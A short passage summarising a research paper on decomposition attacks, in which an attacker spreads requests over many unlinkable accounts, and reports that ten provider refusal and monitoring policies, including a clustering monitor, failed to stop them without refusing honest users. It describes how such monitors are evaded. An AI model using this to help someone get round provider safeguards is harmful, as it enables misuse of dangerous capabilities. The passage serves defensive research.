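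Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove three results for the case where a provider can't link an attacker's accounts. If honest people who ask for the same things use long-standing accounts, the provider can be more suspicious of new ones. If those people also use new accounts, the provider can't block the attacker without blocking them too. The provider loses even the advantage from long-standing accounts if the attacker can keep trying.

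Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, and none stopped the attacks while refusing few honest requests. One of them, adapted from the clustering monitor, blocked nothing at the setting chosen to limit false refusals. This test was harder than the one in the monitor's original paper because it included honest users who asked for exactly the same help as the attacker.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs a reliable way to link identities, a real cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. The cost would have to be far above $30 to deter someone who expects a seven-figure ransom, and honest newcomers would pay it too. For advanced biology, Anthropic has concluded that the only safe approach is to offer the most capable help through programmes for trusted users.
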